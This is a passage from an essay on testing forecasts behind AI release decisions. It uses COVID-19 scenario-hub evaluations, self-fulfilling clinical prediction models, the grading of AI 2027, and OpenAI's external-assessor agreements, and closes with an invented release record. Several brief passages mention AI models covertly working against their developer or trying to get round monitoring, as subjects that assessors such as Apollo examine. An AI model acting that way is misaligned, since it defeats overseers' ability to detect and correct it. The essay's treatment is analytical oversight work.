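Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem on a much larger scale. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several research teams to project the epidemic months ahead under shared sets of assumptions, and produced nearly 1.8 million projections for the country and individual states. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) checked the 14 rounds that the Hub published between February 2021 and November 2022 in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths under four scenarios, for 12 to 52 weeks.

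Most rounds crossed two uncertainties, with an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each. For example, if the scenarios assumed that 70% or 80% of people would get vaccinated, the evaluators checked whether the real figure fell in between. They had enough data to check 19 of the 28 pairs of assumptions, and 14 of those pairs mostly held. They couldn't check the assumptions about measures such as distancing, because they found no sufficiently detailed data on compliance.

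New variants of the virus were a bigger problem. In half of the rounds, the change in dominant variant differed sharply from what the scenarios assumed. Unanticipated variants became dominant an average of 22 weeks into the projection period, with a median of 16 weeks. The Hub also took about five weeks to publish projections after agreeing on scenarios, and it cancelled one further round because Omicron arrived before the round was finished.

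To judge the models separately from the assumptions, Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after an unanticipated variant had taken over. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario closest to what happened, or two if they couldn't choose between them, which left 31% of all scenario-week combinations. The table shows how the Hub's combined forecast did on these. The error score penalises intervals that are wide or miss the outcome, and a ratio below 1 means the Hub did better.

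| | Cases | Hospitalisations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the combined forecast's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single team's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Error relative to assuming that numbers stay the same | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The paper's abstract describes the coverage as "near target levels", which seems generous, since outcomes fell outside the Hub's intervals about 21% of the time instead of 5%. Still, the combined forecast was much less overconfident than the individual teams' forecasts. It averages the teams' probabilities after dropping the most extreme ones, which preserves their disagreements. If half the teams expect 100 to 200 deaths and half expect 500 to 600, averaging probabilities covers both ranges, while averaging the ends of the intervals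 would give 300 to 400, which no team expects. The combined forecast had the lowest error in 19 of 42 comparisons and was among the best three in 39.

The comparison with four-week forecasts is imperfect because each side had an advantage. The forecasters usually had newer data, and the Hub's most realistic scenario was chosen afterwards. The Hub also beat a model that extended recent trends, but it was only moderately good at predicting whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat. It was right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It anticipated only 24% of the increases, when hospitals most need a warning.

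### Wrong assumptions and wrong models

In the summer of 2021, the Hub's scenarios were about right on how easily the Delta variant spread, but the teams missed the timing and size of the wave. This was mainly a failure of the models, as vaccine protection had faded faster than the teams expected and people had probably changed their behaviour while case numbers were low. In December, Omicron overtook a later round whose scenarios included no such variant, so the main failure was in the assumptions. After that, the Hub regularly included variants that might evade immunity in its scenarios.

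A projection can also be accurate despite wrong assumptions. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the projections with the most realistic assumptions didn't get the best score. Howerton and colleagues suggest that teams could check for this by rerunning their models later with the assumptions corrected. The difference between the original projection and the rerun is the error from the assumptions, and any error left in the rerun comes from the model. OpenAI separated the errors in its deployment simulations in a similar way, by replaying conversations again after release.

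To do this for an AI release, the developer has to save the forecast, a working copy of the forecasting model, and the value it assumed for everything outside the model, such as the number of accounts or the date of a rival's launch. It also needs a source that will later show the real values. Without the working copy, nobody can rerun the model, and the forecasters can blame any miss on whichever assumption failed. The Hub's teams all submitted their projections to one public repository in the same format. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes standard software for collecting, combining and scoring such projections, which AI forecasters could adapt.

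The evaluation doesn't test the comparison that decision-makers rely on most. The Hub's projections informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide age range from September 2022, and nobody can observe what would have happened that autumn without the recommendation. Howerton and colleagues explain that a forecast meant to inform such a decision should be judged on the difference it predicts between the scenarios with and without the measure, but they did not attempt this. A model can predict that difference correctly even if its totals are wrong. For example, if it predicts 1,100 deaths without boosters and 900 with them, and the true numbers are 800 and 600, it is still right that boosters prevent 200 deaths.

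### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast can become more accurate while its use makes outcomes worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. Because the treatment has severe side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. But radiotherapy works only on fast-growing tumours.

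With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, and a rule that only patients with predicted survival above 60% get treatment, the result looks like this:

| Tumour | Predicted six-month survival | Actual survival before the rule | Actual survival under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70%, with treatment |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 50% | 30%, without treatment |

The rule causes 20 additional deaths, yet the model separates survivors from other patients better than before. A standard measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between the groups. A hospital that monitored only this number would conclude that the rule was a success.

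A forecast that helps people can look less accurate as a result. For example, if hospital staff follow up with patients who are predicted to be readmitted and keep them well, the predicted readmissions don't happen. What a change in accuracy means therefore depends on who was treated before and who is treated now.

A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, since only 30% of the patients with a 50% forecast survived. But good calibration before and after deployment doesn't prove that a model is useful either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting with two groups, a model is well calibrated both times only if patients got the same treatment as before or the change in treatment made no difference to those affected.

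That result concerns a single forecast that does not specify the treatment. Separate forecasts for each option, such as "50% with radiotherapy, 30% without", could have prevented the mistake. Like the pair of forecasts at the threshold gate, they would have stayed correct under the new rule.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a forecast is useful by giving it to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then comparing how the two groups' patients do. An AI company could try this with its many small decisions, such as which safeguards to apply to each new feature, but it releases too few leading models to do the same with them.

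### What different tests can identify

The tests below run roughly from strongest to weakest as ways of checking what a different decision would have led to.

| Test | What it can identify | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random access | The effect of having access on the people in a lottery | Effects that spread to people without access |
| Random timing of access | The effect of getting access some weeks earlier | Effects that take longer than the wait |
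| Natural experiment | The effect of an outside event that changed access | Other differences between the groups compared |
| Forecast frozen before release | Accuracy under the option chosen | The rejected option |
| Test of one part of the model | Accuracy of one step, such as the rate of repair | Errors in how the steps combine |
| Backtest | Whether the method would have worked on past releases | Changes in release policy, and the forecaster's hindsight |

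Granting access at random is the strongest test because it checks the forecasts for both options at once. If forecasters say that users with a new model will fix security flaws in 10 days and users without it in 15, the developer can hold a lottery among people on a waiting list and measure how long each group takes. Randomizing when people get access is easier to defend because everybody gets the model eventually, but the comparison ends once they do. Neither test is much use for checking forecasts of very rare crimes or suitable for a model that looks dangerous.

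In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control changes access for one group and not for another. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Suppose that Italian programmers' output fell by 6% during the block while French programmers' output rose by 2%. If output in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the estimated effect of the block is a fall of 8 percentage points. This is the effect of suddenly and temporarily blocking a tool that some people already relied on and that others could still use by getting round the block. It is weak evidence of what output would have been if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

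The Italian case is useful because the regulator acted over privacy and not because of anything programmers were doing. OpenAI's halt to GPT-6.1 Astra is much less useful for this purpose because the company stopped the rollout over the model's behaviour. Comparing Astra with models the company released would mix the effect of the halt with the differences between the models. Researchers could learn more from a delay caused by a chip shortage.

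Freezing a forecast before release prevents the forecaster from adjusting it later, but judging frozen forecasts still takes many releases. Suppose a developer's 95% intervals are as overconfident as the Hub's and contain the outcome only 79% of the time. The developer should expect about two misses in ten releases. Well-calibrated 95% intervals would produce two or more misses about 9% of the time, so ten releases aren't enough to distinguish overconfidence from bad luck.

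Testing each part of a forecast separately doesn't show that the whole forecast is right. If a forecast multiplies three quantities and each is 20% too high, the result is 73% too high. In a backtest, forecasters also know how the old releases turned out and can keep changing the method until it fits. But a developer can run both kinds of test for a model it never releases.

### Grading AI 2027

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the 2025 predictions in its AI 2027 scenario with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). It estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

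The 65% depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly grown as predicted. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because they were less interested in computing power than in what it would make possible. That is reasonable, but they chose the weights after they knew the results, which is why the scoring method needs to be frozen along with the forecast.

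Grades for individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on a coding benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group first published, which contained an error.

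The worst grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one of the graders explains that the score was low mostly because the baseline changed. The group had guessed at the speed-up in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers were slower with AI tools, and it later decided that the guess had been too high. Suppose forecasters think AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.3 and expect 1.6 a year later. They then learn that the first figure should have been 1.0, and measure 1.3 at the end of the year. The speed-up grew by 0.3, as predicted, but comparing the final figure with the original baseline shows no growth.

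A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong points out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong. AI 2027 also gives a single path without intervals, so its coverage can't be checked as Howerton and colleagues did for the Hub. In his AXRP interview, Lifland says the group wanted specific hypotheses and accepted that the details made the story less likely, so a single average pace is a rather crude grade for it.

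Participants in a survey of forecasts for 2025 also overestimated progress on the coding benchmark, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response to the lower-than-expected benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project's errors thus partly reflect what was hard to predict in 2025, not only its own assumptions.

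If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the story's 2027 events would have stretched from late 2027 to mid-2029. But in 2026, according to thezvi, METR's November findings on Anthropic put AI's contribution to research several months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate is very uncertain, but it at least suggests that one year's average pace is a poor guide to the next when progress may be accelerating.

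Later grades will also have to account for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, which came in 2026 and so don't affect the grades for 2025. Suppose a company advances at 65% of the predicted pace over a year that includes a five-week pause. If all work stopped during the pause, its pace in the other 47 weeks was 72%. If some research continued, the right figure lies between the two. Pauses affect some predictions more than others. *AI 2027* predicted annualised revenue of $55 billion for its leading company in 2026, and a company that withheld its best model could miss that target even if the model was as capable as predicted. A fair grade would therefore score capability, access and revenue separately, and record how long each pause lasted and which work it stopped.

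### When withheld models disappear from the data

Capability is harder to grade when the most capable models aren't public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's estimate relied on three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

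Statisticians would call these data *missing not at random*, because whether a model's score is missing depends on the score itself. Suppose a company's successive models score 150, 154, 162 and 170 on some index, and it withholds any model that scores above 160. Outsiders see two models and a gain of 4 points. They miss the next two gains, of 8 points each, and may conclude that progress has stalled when it has doubled in speed. Collecting more data on public models doesn't help. Outsiders could at least mark a withheld model as missing, with the date its training ended, instead of drawing a line through only the public scores.

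When a developer withholds a model, there are also no public conversations or incidents to check a forecast of its behaviour against. Even for released models, independent measurement depends heavily on developers. Five of the six latest model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* were partnerships with the developer. METR carried out the sixth, which covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the companies' involvement.

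Access to internal data helps only if the evaluator can explain what it found. METR spent 11 weeks on its review of Anthropic, interviewed about 15 staff and wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything, and METR could say only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions limited how precisely METR could state its estimates, and that METR's team partly disagreed about those estimates. METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

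Outside review can still expose weak reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its framing and small sample.

### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company could fill part of this gap. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's earlier arrangements, which centred on testing models to check claims about their capabilities and safeguards. The new assessors can also examine material from training and internal use. Most of the terms below come from thezvi's account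 of the agreements.

| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI agrees the models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
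| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessors could check some forecasts that nobody outside could check before. If OpenAI predicted that a model would try to get round its monitoring fewer than 5 times in 100,000 internal tasks, Apollo could compare that prediction with the records of flagged behaviour. Transluce's plans for 2027 may be even more relevant. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Transluce intends to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for the public. Forecasters, who now have to guess how OpenAI makes that decision, would then know more about it.

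The agreements also leave large gaps. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI can't suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can withhold the supporting evidence. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

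Even with full access, an assessor can measure only how a withheld model behaves inside the company, not what the public would have done with it or how rivals would have reacted. However, a developer could give assessors its forecasts for each option before a decision, and the assessors could later publish the scores without revealing the confidential details. None of the announced agreements appears to include this.

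### A record for one release

The developer with 20 partner firms could prepare for such a check before deciding on general access. In this invented record, a break-in counts if investigators find that the attackers used the new model.

| Item | Entry, frozen on 15 February |
|---|---|
| Options | Release: open the model to everyone, half of the waiting list on 1 March and the rest on 29 March, by lottery. Hold: keep it with the 20 firms until 1 June |
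| Decision rule | Release if this is expected to add no more than 30 break-ins from March to May |
| Forecast if released | 24 break-ins, with a 90% interval of 8 to 70 |
| Forecast if held | 6 break-ins, with a 90% interval of 2 to 15 |
| Simple comparison | 12 break-ins, the number for the previous model in its last three months |
| Assumptions | 5 million accounts by the end of May if released; the same safeguards throughout; no rival model that matches this one on a named security test before June |
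| Measurements | An outside security firm counts break-ins by the same written definition under either option; the developer logs accounts and changes to safeguards |
| Extra test | Compare how quickly the two halves of the waiting list fix security flaws in March |
| Saved material | The forecasting model, its inputs and the reasons for the final decision, with a copy held by an outside assessor |
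| Review | 15 June, whichever option the developer chooses |

The expected increase is 18, so the developer releases the AI model. By the end of May the security firm has counted 60 break-ins, 36 more than forecast. The other assumptions held, but the AI model had 10 million accounts instead of 5 million. When the reviewers rerun the forecasting model with the correct number, it gives 45 break-ins. The wrong assumption about accounts thus accounts for 21 of the 36 missed break-ins, and the other 15 come from the forecasting model or from chance. The result is inside the 90% interval, and the forecast was closer than the simple comparison. The forecasters should still find out why they were so wrong about accounts, because the corrected figure is 39 above the forecast for holding, and an expected increase that large would have led the developer to hold.

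If the decision rule had led the developer to hold and the firm had counted 7 break-ins, the reviewers would have recorded the forecast of 6 as close and the forecast of 24 as untested.
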